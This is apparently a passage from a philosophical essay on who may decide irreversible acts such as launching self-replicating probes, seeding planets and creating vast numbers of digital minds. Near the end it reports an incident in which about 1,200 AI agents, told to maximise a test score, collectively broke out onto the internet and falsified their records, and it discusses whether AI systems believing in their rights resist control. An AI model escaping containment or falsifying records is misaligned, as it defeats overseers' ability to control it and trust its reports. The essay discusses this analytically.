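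The case is weaker for a probe that poses no danger to Earth and only settles distant stars. Most people's lives would go on as before, so by this measure their stakes could be close to zero, while the company's engineers would have more at stake. Nearly all the large stakes would belong to people who do not yet exist. If population and lifespans stayed at roughly today's level for a million years, about 12,500 people would be born for every person now alive. If they all had equal stakes, the living would be entitled to less than 0.01 per cent of the votes.

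### People who do not exist yet

Goodin calls future people "ontologically disenfranchised", because they cannot vote until they exist. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that leaving them out of a decision does not breach the all-affected principle, because people today cannot affect anyone who will live many generations from now. A common reason for this view is the non-identity problem. A large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries it has changed which people exist. Those people could not complain that the decision had made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born.

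Even if this is right, it matters how well those people's lives go, whoever they turn out to be. The non-identity problem does undermine the idea that a launch wrongs particular future individuals because they didn't consent to it. Jonas also accepts that someone who does not exist has no rights. He models the duty to the future on parents' responsibility for their children, which does not depend on the children's agreement.

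People who cannot vote could still have representatives. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of those who cannot speak for themselves to trustees, chosen for how well they are likely to consider those people's interests. They favour having the whole electorate act as trustee for future generations. They think designing institutions on the assumption that childless people don't care about the future would be insulting and might make the assumption true. Everyone alive would then have an equal vote on the probe, but would cast it mostly on behalf of other people.

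Goodin doubts that personal guardianship can extend so far. He imagines a family in which everyone has two children and a new generation is born every 30 years. He counts 256 descendants after 300 years, but ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his argument. Nobody can care about that many strangers as they care about their own children, or know what the strangers will want. He would rather write duties to the future into law, and perhaps appoint a Commissioner for the Future to complain when governments neglect those duties. A majority could still overrule the commissioner, but Goodin thinks that would be undemocratic.

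Goodin also argues that one generation may not bind the next, because later electorates have an equal right to govern themselves. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that respect for people's choices is no reason to let them sell themselves into slavery. Goodin's argument permits ordinary laws, because later voters can repeal them, but not a probe launch. Taken strictly, it would forbid far too much, since every generation makes changes that its successors cannot undo, such as building cities and driving species extinct. It is more plausible as a reason to leave later generations as many choices as possible. Unlike option value, this reason for waiting applies even if nobody will learn anything in the meantime.

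People today also cannot safely count on their descendants' approval. In passages quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas warns that successors' wishes "can be of our own making". If people deprived of their dignity never complained, he writes, "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation". The warning applies most directly to altering human nature, because whoever redesigned people could also make them approve of the changes.

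Häyry (2026), in *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, uses the lack of consent to argue against settling other star systems. The settlers' descendants would face dangerous conditions and totalitarian regimes that they never chose, with little control over their lives, reproduction or deaths. He thinks this would be unacceptable even if later generations did better than people on Earth. *The final frontier*, a paper on the bioethics of space missions, raises the related problem that travellers could agree to heritable changes that might help people live in space, but their descendants could not.

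Every parent exposes a child to risks that the child never accepted, so lack of consent cannot be the whole objection. Häyry's case is worse because the children could not leave. A person born under a bad government on Earth can sometimes emigrate, and the threat of leaving may make the government listen. In a distant colony where one authority controlled the air, people might be unable to leave or to object.

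In a reply to Häyry, Steven Firth argues that the precautionary principle Häyry relies on wrongly treats abstaining as ethically neutral. If humanity stayed on Earth and a catastrophe killed everyone, the victims would not have agreed to that risk either. Firth thinks any moral failure would lie in missions designed and governed without regard to ethical and social questions, not in space exploration itself. He is right that abstaining also needs a justification. But a generation that stays on Earth usually leaves the next one free to go, while settlers who cannot return make the choice for all their descendants. The lack of consent therefore counts more heavily against settling than against staying, unless the danger of staying is so great that there may be no next generation.

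### Whether humanity can decide anything

Some critics object to the idea that humanity should decide because they doubt that "humanity" refers to anyone who could. The astronomer Martin Rees has complained of "pretentious rhetoric" in which "we" means the whole of humanity. Jason Wright and Michael Oman-Reagan, who study the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, object to a classic paper in their field because its "we" seems to mean those who explored and colonised the Earth and not those they colonised.

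Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, defends the collective "we". He argues that humans are a single species and that a large enough catastrophe would kill them all, whatever their culture or politics. Critics of this "we" also use it when they discuss humanity's future. His best example is the eradication of smallpox. Nobody asked which humanity it would save, and people in Chicago had good reason to support vaccination in West Bengal. He adds that people can benefit from great projects without taking part in them, as he benefits from the Bolshoi Ballet without being able to dance.

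These arguments show that humanity can share interests and suffer harm, but not that it can make decisions. In a footnote, Ćirković mentions the objection that nobody may speak for humanity without authority from the United Nations or a similar body. He says the objection fails but leaves the reasons for another occasion. His own example suggests that authority matters, because the smallpox campaign had some. The World Health Assembly, in which most of the world's governments had a seat, voted for eradication in 1959.

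Humanity could become able to make decisions as a whole in the same way nations did. France can sign a treaty only because people accept certain officials and procedures as acting for France. The law of the sea already vests rights to deep-seabed minerals in mankind as a whole, with an international authority acting on its behalf. An institution for launches would also need to settle who belongs to humanity, including whether digital minds have a vote.

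Even then, the critics' worry about who "we" are would remain, because powerful countries could control the institution and call their own decision humanity's. If governments representing 60 per cent of the world's people approved a launch, announcing that humanity had consented would be misleading, since governments representing some 3.2 billion people would not have. Those people might still be obliged to accept the result, but only if they had a fair chance to prevent it.

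## Self-replicating probes and settlement of other star systems

If self-replicating probes work as their designers hope, one country or company could settle most of the Galaxy with a single launch. They can work only if a machine can build a copy of itself from the material it finds at another star.

### How one probe becomes billions

The engineer Robert Freitas published the first design for such a probe in 1980. Its payload was a robotic factory of about 450 tonnes. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) bases a more modern version on this factory. The probe brakes at a star and lands its factory on an asteroid or moon. Excavators dig up rock, and processors separate it into metals, ceramics and the ingredients of plastics. Printers turn these into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more machinery until the factory reaches full size. The factory then builds new probes,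 copies its own instructions into each, and sends them to other stars.

Ellery expects most stars to have suitable rock, because the same chemistry forms it everywhere. But a probe also cannot copy itself unless it can make every essential part, including its furnaces, computers and engines. Ellery's group has 3D-printed an electric motor, but had not printed working computer circuits when he wrote *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022). "Imminent" therefore seems too strong a word for self-replicating probes.

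If it can make them all, the numbers grow very fast. Suppose every probe builds two more in each generation and keeps working, so that the total triples each time. After 24 generations one probe has become 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, while the Galaxy has some 250 billion stars. (Ellery's own figure is 424 billion, but his formula adds up the totals from every generation and so counts the older probes repeatedly.)

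Ellery assumes that copying takes a few years and that the first journeys, at a tenth of the speed of light, take about a century. The early generations soon occupy the nearby stars, so later ones have to travel further. The whole process therefore takes about a million years, the time needed to cross the Galaxy at that speed. Freitas allowed 500 years for each copy, but over 24 generations this would add only 12,000 years. The senders pay for just the first probe, and the rest would keep spreading even if the senders died out.

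A cheap probe would be much slower. According to *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, Gregory Matloff calculates that a craft relying on the gravity of planets for its speed would take 1,000 to 10,000 years to travel one light year. More advanced probes would almost certainly overtake it. So people could probably still catch such a craft centuries after a small company launched it, if they knew about it and cared enough to build something faster.

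### Reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines, which supply material for solar collectors that orbit the Sun and power more mines. After 31 years Mercury has been completely dismantled, and the collectors made from it capture enough sunlight to launch the probes. Electromagnetic launchers accelerate the probes, so each one has to carry fuel only for braking.

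They assume that a third of the Sun's output reaches the launchers, which waste half of it, and that the self-replicating part of each probe weighs 30 grams. They also assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds, and 40 at the highest speed because dust would destroy most of those.

| How the probe brakes | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Energy for all launches | Time to collect it |
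|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket, slowed by the expansion of the universe | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

These times depend heavily on the assumption that the replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the figure by pointing to seeds such as acorns, but nobody knows how to build a self-replicating machine that small. With a 500-tonne replicator, close to Freitas's design, collecting the energy would take between 754 and 11,400 years.

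They acknowledge that dust is another weak point. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is R = exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, R would be roughly 700 trillion.

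A company acting alone would not need to reach every galaxy, but launching even one of the 35-tonne probes would take about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules before any losses, or some ten months of the world's present energy use. For now, this energy requirement protects everyone else fairly well from a unilateral launch. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the protection to weaken as a civilisation's energy supply grows, because smaller and smaller groups will be able to launch a probe. Among the groups that might do so, they mention space enthusiasts, some religious groups, utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and people trying to escape from a government.

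### Sagan, Newman and Tipler

The physicist Frank Tipler extended an argument by Michael Hart, which Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) summarises: if even one civilisation had decided to send out these probes, they should have reached every star by now. Nobody has found one in the Solar System, so Tipler concluded that humans are alone.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build the probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they compared the probes to viruses that would multiply unchecked, endanger their makers and any species they met, and eventually consume a large share of the Galaxy's raw materials. They argued that other civilisations had presumably seen this danger and held back, and that humans would do the same once they had the technology. Their conclusion depends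 on their assumption that the probes would copy themselves much faster than Tipler had assumed.

Ellery thinks their answer fails because it has to hold for every civilisation, while Tipler's argument requires only one to launch probes. Armstrong and Sandberg add that it has to hold for every group able to launch them within each civilisation. If each of a thousand groups independently had a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back is about 0.004 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse on a galactic scale, though some of the groups might be reckless or selfish rather than mistaken.

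The apparent absence of probes does not show whether civilisations would be prudent enough not to launch them. There may be nobody else in the Galaxy, the machines may be impossible to build, or quiet ones may be here already. Freitas argued in 1983 that the evidence rules out only civilisations whose technology consumes a lot of resources and is easy to see. Sagan and Newman may have been right that launching is unwise but wrong to expect that nobody would do it, so their argument gives little reason to hope that people will hold back voluntarily.

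### A built-in limit on copying

Ellery doubts that people will give up such a useful technology, so he would limit how often each machine can copy itself. His model is the telomere, a cap of repeated DNA at the end of a chromosome. It loses 50 to 200 units each time a human cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. A probe could carry a similar counter. According to the editorial, the counter would degrade the computer's memory once the probe reached its limit, and a kind of computer virus would corrupt the production of new electronic brains.

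Ellery also wants error-correcting codes in the instructions, so that copies do not change from one generation to the next. He has considered kill switches that cut off a central supply of some essential ingredient, but these would not work on an interstellar probe, which has to gather all its own materials.

Cancer shows how the counter can fail. Between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the others lengthen them in a different way. Ellery concludes that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to the same kind of runaway replication. According to the editorial, people have yet to explore the further protections that probes would need.

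Even a very small failure rate would matter because there would be so many copies. If the counter failed once in every billion copies, filling the Galaxy would produce about 280 probes without a limit, and their descendants would keep multiplying after the others had stopped. To reduce the expected number of failures to 0.001, the counter could fail only about once in 300 trillion copies. No test on Earth could confirm such a rate directly, so engineers would have to rely on their reasoning about the design.

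Error correction would make failures rarer, but a lineage that lost its counter and kept its error correction would be less likely to die out from accumulated copying errors. One researcher whom Ellery cites expects such errors to build up until the probes stop working. Similarly, Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, think a replicator would probably wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies.

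A low limit on the number of generations would be more useful than a high one. If probes triple in number each generation and stop after five generations, they leave 243 machines, which people might be able to find. A limit of 24 generations lets the probes fill the Galaxy before they stop. Either limit guards only against accidents, since a company that wanted unlimited copies could leave it out.

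People could also try to recall the probes by radio. Ellery suggests broadcasting improved designs to them, and an order to stop would travel the same way, faster than any probe. But a probe would carry on if its receiver broke or its makers had programmed it to ignore such orders. If the probes did accept them, anyone who learned to imitate the signal could take control of all the probes in range. A recall system makes a launch less irreversible, but the makers have to build it in before the probe leaves.

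### The case for barring a launch by one actor

Even if every probe works as intended, competition between settlers could waste much of what they find. In a model by Robin Hanson, which Armstrong and Sandberg discuss, settlers spread in short hops from star to star. Those who use everything they find to move on reach the next star before those who save some of it. After many hops, nearly everyone at the frontier descends from the hastiest settlers, who have left little of use behind. A careful group that tried to set an example would fall behind, so preventing this would require an agreement that bound everyone before they left.

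Armstrong and Sandberg reply that long jumps allow little of this kind of selection. If probes go directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies, and from there to the stars around them, there are only two or three generations. This is a good answer for a civilisation rich enough to afford fast probes, but less reassuring for a company with one slow probe, which would have to spread by short hops. Hanson's race therefore looks most likely after a launch that a small group could afford.

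Jordan Stone has argued since 2025 that settling many stars could endanger everyone. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Jordan Stone, 2026), he names the four dangers to a galactic civilisation that worry him most. One is vacuum decay, in which a very high-energy experiment shifts empty space into a more stable state and destroys everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. The others are armed self-replicating spacecraft, ideas so contagious and harmful that they ruin civilisations, and faster-than-light travel, which might allow attacks nobody could see coming.

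Stone acknowledges that all of this is speculative. His probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation ranges from 20 to 70 per cent "depending on the day". He also thinks any plan made now to prevent them is very likely to be bad.

Stone quotes Toby Ord, who argues that settling other stars protects people against local disasters, but that every new settlement is another place where somebody could cause a disaster that nobody can contain. Ord says a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century".

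A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each settlement has a probability q of dying out in a local disaster this century, and a probability p of causing one that kills everyone everywhere. With n independent settlements, the chance that nobody survives is roughly qⁿ + np, as long as np is small. If q is one in ten and p is one in a trillion, this chance is about 10 per cent with one settlement and lowest with twelve, at about 13 in a trillion. With 100 billion settlements, it is back to almost 10 per cent. If p were a million times larger, the safest number of settlements would fall only to six.

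These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the value of the extra lives. But over a wide range of assumptions, having a handful of settlements is safest, and a self-replicating probe without a reliable limit would soon exceed that number.

It doesn't follow that a galactic civilisation must eventually destroy itself. Disaster becomes almost certain over time if the chance per century stays above some fixed level greater than zero. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every century, the probability that disaster ever happens is only about 19 per cent. Stone himself thinks one of the best reasons to worry less is that advanced civilisations might come to share values, or at least agree not to run such experiments.

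### Peppiatt's argument

In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues for delay because of the suffering that settlement could cause. His examples include factory farming on many worlds, totalitarian colonies, war, and digital minds that suffer. The argument runs as follows:

1. People ought not to do something now if it meets four conditions: it is effectively irreversible; it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe; they cannot reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions; and they can postpone the act without giving up comparable benefits.
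2. Starting an irreversible process of space settlement meets all four conditions.
3. So people ought not to start one now.

The first premise is close to the economists' case for waiting, but it requires no estimate of how likely or how large the catastrophe is. Peppiatt counts a risk as non-negligible if people can be confident that its probability stays above some level greater than zero. This condition is easy to meet, so whether an act is forbidden depends mainly on the last two conditions, which seem able to separate forbidden acts from permitted ones. For example, vaccinating children against a deadly new disease might carry an unknown risk of disaster, but people would die if it were postponed.

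The second premise is more open to dispute. Launching self-replicating probes is probably irreversible in practice, at least if the probes are fast, and nobody can now guarantee that distant colonies will treat their inhabitants well. The condition about postponement is harder to meet, because a government that expected a cruel rival to launch next year could accept the first premise and deny that it could safely wait. Like the argument from option value, Peppiatt's argument is therefore strongest as a reason for a general agreement to wait.

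The philosopher Émile Torres opposes settlement using a maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. Maximin counts against settlement only if the worst settled future is worse than the worst future on Earth. That is plausible, since a galaxy could contain far more suffering than a planet. But the rule takes no account of probability, so it would forbid settlement even if the chance of a terrible future were one in a trillion. Peppiatt's argument is more persuasive because it allows people to go ahead once they can reliably prevent the harm.

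### Sending microbes to lifeless worlds

A probe that cannot copy itself can still carry something that can, such as microbes. In 1973 Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel discussed directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of microbes to other planets. In a letter to *Physics Today*, Ornstein describes this as another way, besides Tipler's self-replicating machines, to colonise without sending people. It would be much easier for a private group than building a replicating factory, because microbes already reproduce and weigh almost nothing.

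Peppiatt includes directed panspermia among the irreversible processes that nobody should start. If microbes sent to another world evolved into animals that could suffer, those animals might endure hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation with nobody there to help. Someone can think it wrong to create a new wilderness full of suffering without thinking it right to destroy wild nature on Earth and kill the animals in it, just as someone can decide against having a child without wishing harm to any living person.

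Others would regard a living planet as an improvement on a dead one. *Greening the Universe* (Owe, 2022) makes an environmental case for expanding into space, based on the value of Earth's ecosphere as a whole, not just its human inhabitants. People who agree could see the spread of life as a duty. Sharing information about the target planet would not resolve this disagreement about values.

Seeding a planet with microbes would be less final than launching self-replicating machines, at least at first. On Earth, around three billion years passed between the earliest microbes and the earliest animals. If life on a seeded planet developed at a similar pace, then for most of that time later generations could in principle send a craft to sterilise the planet without killing anything that could suffer. But they would have to find it and agree to do it, and sterilising a planet would be much harder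 than leaving it alone. They also could not restore any native life that the microbes had replaced. If that life were microbial and lived underground, it might be impossible to detect from many light years away.

### The case against the bar

Supporters of early settlement see it as insurance. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a nearby exploding star could destroy a civilisation that occupied only a few systems, and that a war could destroy one confined to a single galaxy. Spreading further would reduce both risks. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some distant galaxies so far away that nothing from here can ever reach them. People who had already settled there would be safe even from vacuum decay that began here after that point.

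Protecting humanity from disaster is a strong reason to settle somewhere other than Earth, but a weaker reason to hurry to other stars. A colony on Mars or in orbit around the Sun would protect humanity against an asteroid or a pandemic, if it could survive without supplies from Earth. Settling other stars would add protection mainly against disasters that could spread through the Solar System, such as a war between planets. If such a disaster seemed likely soon, a ban on leaving the Solar System could be fatal, so any ban should probably allow people to reconsider it quickly in an emergency.

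Delay also puts galaxies out of reach. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light could travel at most about 13 billion light years. Each year, the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by a little under one light year and puts roughly one of the four billion reachable galaxies out of range. Waiting ten thousand years would mean losing about two galaxies in every million. As in Bostrom's calculation, a small improvement in how people used the rest would make up for the loss.

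A third objection to the bar is that defence may be easier than attack between stars, in which case one bad settlement could not conquer the others. Stone now leans towards this view because of basic physics, though he thinks the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. He mentions a field of debris around a star system as one defence. This might work because, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a gram of dust contains enough material for nearly 700 million grains, each able to destroy an unshielded probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. An attacker could slow down, which would give the defenders more time, or carry a shield, which would make the attack require more resources.

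If defence is easier than attack, settlers have less to fear from one another, and an armed probe is less likely to destroy an established civilisation. But first arrivals could also keep what they took, which strengthens the objection that a company launching alone permanently takes something from everyone else. Strong defences would also not protect anyone from vacuum decay.

### Settlement within the Solar System

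Many people who want to restrict interstellar launches would still allow settlements on the Moon or Mars. Peppiatt excludes settlement within the Solar System from his argument because he thinks people may be able to govern it more reliably. A message takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, but more than four years to reach the nearest star. Inspectors could visit a Martian colony, and its inhabitants would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all their descendants. They would still have time to do this after founding a colony on Mars.

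The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion within the Solar System is itself a threat to human survival. Rockets that carry people can also carry warheads, and a government that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to steer one towards it. He expects colonies to seek independence, diverge from Earth and perhaps in time from the human species, and come into conflict with Earth. He therefore wants humanity to give up large-scale colonisation but keep using space to protect and study the Earth.

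Deudney is right that a colony close enough to govern is also close enough to attack. But the danger from asteroids comes mainly from the equipment for moving them, which is large and would be visible to other governments. Governments could jointly control that equipment without forbidding anyone to live on Mars. His worry about independence is harder to answer, because a colony that no longer needs supplies has less reason to accept inspectors. This is another reason to decide on self-sufficiency separately from the first landing.

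Self-replicating machines should not get the same leniency merely because they stay near the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines that start with a square kilometre of solar panels dismantle Mercury within 31 years, and the resulting collectors could block much of Earth's sunlight. A company could therefore change a condition on which everybody depends without leaving the Solar System.

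### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Four articles of the 1967 treaty apply most directly to a launch. Article I requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, whatever their level of development. It also leaves every country free to explore and use space without discrimination. A government that licensed a probe could appeal to that freedom, and would probably argue that knowledge of other stars benefits everyone.

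Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any nation to appropriate a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The United States, for example, could not legally acquire a planet by filling it with probes. But the article governs legal claims, and a probe could dismantle a planet without holding title to it. If a probe's copies occupied every useful asteroid around a star, later arrivals would have none left to use, regardless of who legally owned them.

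Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for licensing its companies' activities in space and for the activities themselves. Read strictly, its requirement of continuing supervision might forbid self-replicating probes altogether. A government can do little to supervise a machine 50 light years away, since its instructions take 50 years to arrive, and the copies might outlast the government by a million years. Practice suggests a looser reading. NASA lost contact with Pioneer 10 in 2003 as the probe headed out of the Solar System, and other governments did not treat that as a breach. But Pioneer 10 cannot copy itself, so a government that wanted to refuse a licence could reasonably distinguish the two cases.

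Article IX requires states to show due regard for one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and consult about harmful interference. The contamination rule is the treaty's clearest obstacle to directed panspermia, but the treaty does not define "harmful". Space agencies have applied the rule mainly to protect places where scientists might look for life, so a government could argue that seeding a dead planet harms nobody.

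The licensing state decides in the first instance whether the launch benefits all countries, whether it can supervise the probe, and whether the contamination would be harmful. Other governments can protest, but the treaty creates no court to hear them and gives them no veto. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by calling the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but it applies only within the Solar System, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

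## Creating vast numbers of digital minds

A company needs a government's authorisation to launch a space probe, but it could create digital minds in its own data centres without asking anyone. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) wrote that they knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of such minds. The first few might change very little, so the case for reserving the decision for humanity as a whole rests mainly on how quickly a few could become billions.

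### From one mind to eight billion

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software can be copied exactly and almost instantly if there is hardware to run it. Suppose a company starts with one digital mind and repeatedly copies all the minds it has, with each round taking ten minutes. With enough computers, it would have 8.6 billion minds after 33 doublings, or five and a half hours, which is more than the eight billion people now alive. The human population took almost fifty years to double most recently.

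But no company has enough computers. Caviola and Saad report a common estimate that a mind like ours needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly that many and draws 700 watts. A company with a million of these chips could fill them with minds in under four hours, but would then have to stop. Running eight billion such minds would take 5.6 terawatts, over one and a half times the world's average electricity output.

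That limit may not last long. Caviola and Saad cite estimates that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. If the number of minds one company could run grew at the combined rate, it would rise from a million to eight billion in about three and a half years. Actual growth would probably be slower, since trends in training need not carry over to running minds, and power stations take years to build. But even if each doubling took twice as long, the increase would take only about seven years.

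Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human. The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that one will exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. The sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously, but Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both expected an even chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

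The participants also estimated how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answers were one year for digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. They disagreed widely, and the mean answer for a billion was 89 years even without those who said it would never happen. Most expected companies to lead, mainly in the United States and China. If the median forecasts are right, a few companies could create a population comparable to humanity in welfare capacity within one or two election cycles.

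### Why the decision is hard to reverse

Creating vast numbers of digital minds is morally irreversible if those minds have interests. Replacing them the way companies ordinarily replace software would make matters worse, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If a company replaced 8.6 billion minds every six months, it would cause about 17 billion deaths a year, nearly 280 times the number of people who die each year.

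*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends that companies store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, and suggests that spending around 0.1 per cent of the cost of running a system on this may be reasonable. But storing eight billion minds and never running them again would be close to deleting them, and a promise to run them would commit an enormous amount of future resources.

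The minds would also have claims while they were running. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income that governments pay because AI has taken people's jobs. Suppose eight billion people each receive $10,000 a year, and 80 billion digital minds then join the scheme. If the same budget is split equally, everyone gets about $909 a year, or $2.50 a day. Most people could not live on that, though a digital mind might do so comfortably. Dividing the money by need would be even worse for humans, since the sum that keeps one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

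Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both still do very well if they agreed in advance on how to divide resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who only wants as much welfare as possible would find the split almost as good as giving everything to digital minds. Humans might find it almost as good as getting everything themselves, but only if digital minds make the world vastly richer. Total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold for humanity's 0.01 per cent to match what it has today. If they grew a million-fold, people would be a hundred times richer.

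Shulman and Bostrom admit that the harder problem is making the agreement last once digital minds are far more numerous and capable than humans. People can negotiate freely before the minds exist, but may later have to accept whatever share the majority is willing to leave them.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or an account of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk of what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, a vast increase in experiences that the beings having them would avoid if they could. He thinks it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of something so large and possibly irreversible.

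He pairs the ban with a duty to research suffering, and the results could end the ban early or extend it. His proposal is therefore closer to the economists' case for waiting than to a permanent prohibition.

Metzinger also begins the research by proposing four necessary conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, represent some of its states as bad, and be unable to experience that representation as merely a representation, so that it cannot distance itself from the pain. If he is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions. For example, a machine might register that its goals had failed without experiencing the failure as its own. But he warns that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering could cause the first instance of it.

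*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. If the supposed error is expecting machines to suffer as humans do, Metzinger does not make it. He expects machine suffering to be very different from ours and perhaps beyond our imagination.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows which systems the ban covers. Metzinger urges caution because we know so little about consciousness, but the same ignorance means a ban would sacrifice more of AI's benefits. If people could tell which systems were conscious, they could ban only those and keep nearly all the benefits of the rest. Because they can't, a developer of any advanced AI might be knowingly risking artificial consciousness. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, already considers it untenable to dismiss the possibility that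 leading systems are conscious. On that view, a strict reading of Metzinger's ban would stop most AI development, including medical research.

The ban might also prevent good lives. Shulman and Bostrom note that on many moral views, never creating billions of happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a delay because, as they observe, people who want the most total welfare possible have no reason to care when it occurs. Metzinger gives priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, so he would accept the loss more readily than Shulman and Bostrom would.

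The last difficulty is checking compliance, since a single mind might run on one chip in a locked room. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers, and suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memories of everything else. That could protect privacy, but during a moratorium everyone would have to agree that the inspector itself was not conscious.

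Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey also worried that a ban could drive research underground or become permanent, and that countries that refused to join could pull ahead. Another worry was that computing power would keep accumulating during the ban, so the number of digital minds might grow faster afterward. Even so, only 8 of 65 thought a moratorium until 2040 would be bad. They were told to ignore feasibility and enforcement, which account for much of the difficulty.

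In the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 69 per cent of Americans supported banning the creation of sentient AI, although only 17 per cent thought some current systems were sentient. About half supported welfare standards for sentient AI, down from 59 per cent in 2021.

### The dispute over model welfare

AI companies already disagree about whether their systems could have interests. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its model Claude. In it, the company says it is unsure whether Claude has moral status but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". In February the company interviewed an older model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences on its retirement, and gave it a blog because it had asked to keep publishing its thoughts.

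Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he states that AIs are not conscious. He argues that Anthropic's approach is circular, because the company trains Claude to express uncertainty about its own status and people then treat what Claude says as evidence. He also objects that the approach encourages Claude to imitate human traits, which makes it appear to have a self. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, since it seems to have evolved to help organisms survive. He adds that a system more capable than humanity may be impossible to control if it believes it has rights. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he has said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable protections.

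His point about circularity is right, but it applies equally to a company that trains its models to deny being conscious, so neither answer would be much evidence. His argument from biology doesn't fully support his conclusion, because he admits that the science is unsettled and says only that consciousness "may" require a living system. Bostrom and Shulman think the right computation would be conscious on any hardware.

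The argument about control doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. Suleyman supports it with a recent incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a test, worked together to break out onto the internet and falsified their records. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. That belief might well have made things worse, but the agents apparently did this without it, so keeping welfare out of training would not be enough to keep such systems under control. Even if believing in their own rights makes systems harder to control, they might still have interests. If they do, the difficulty of controlling them would be a reason not to create them in large numbers.

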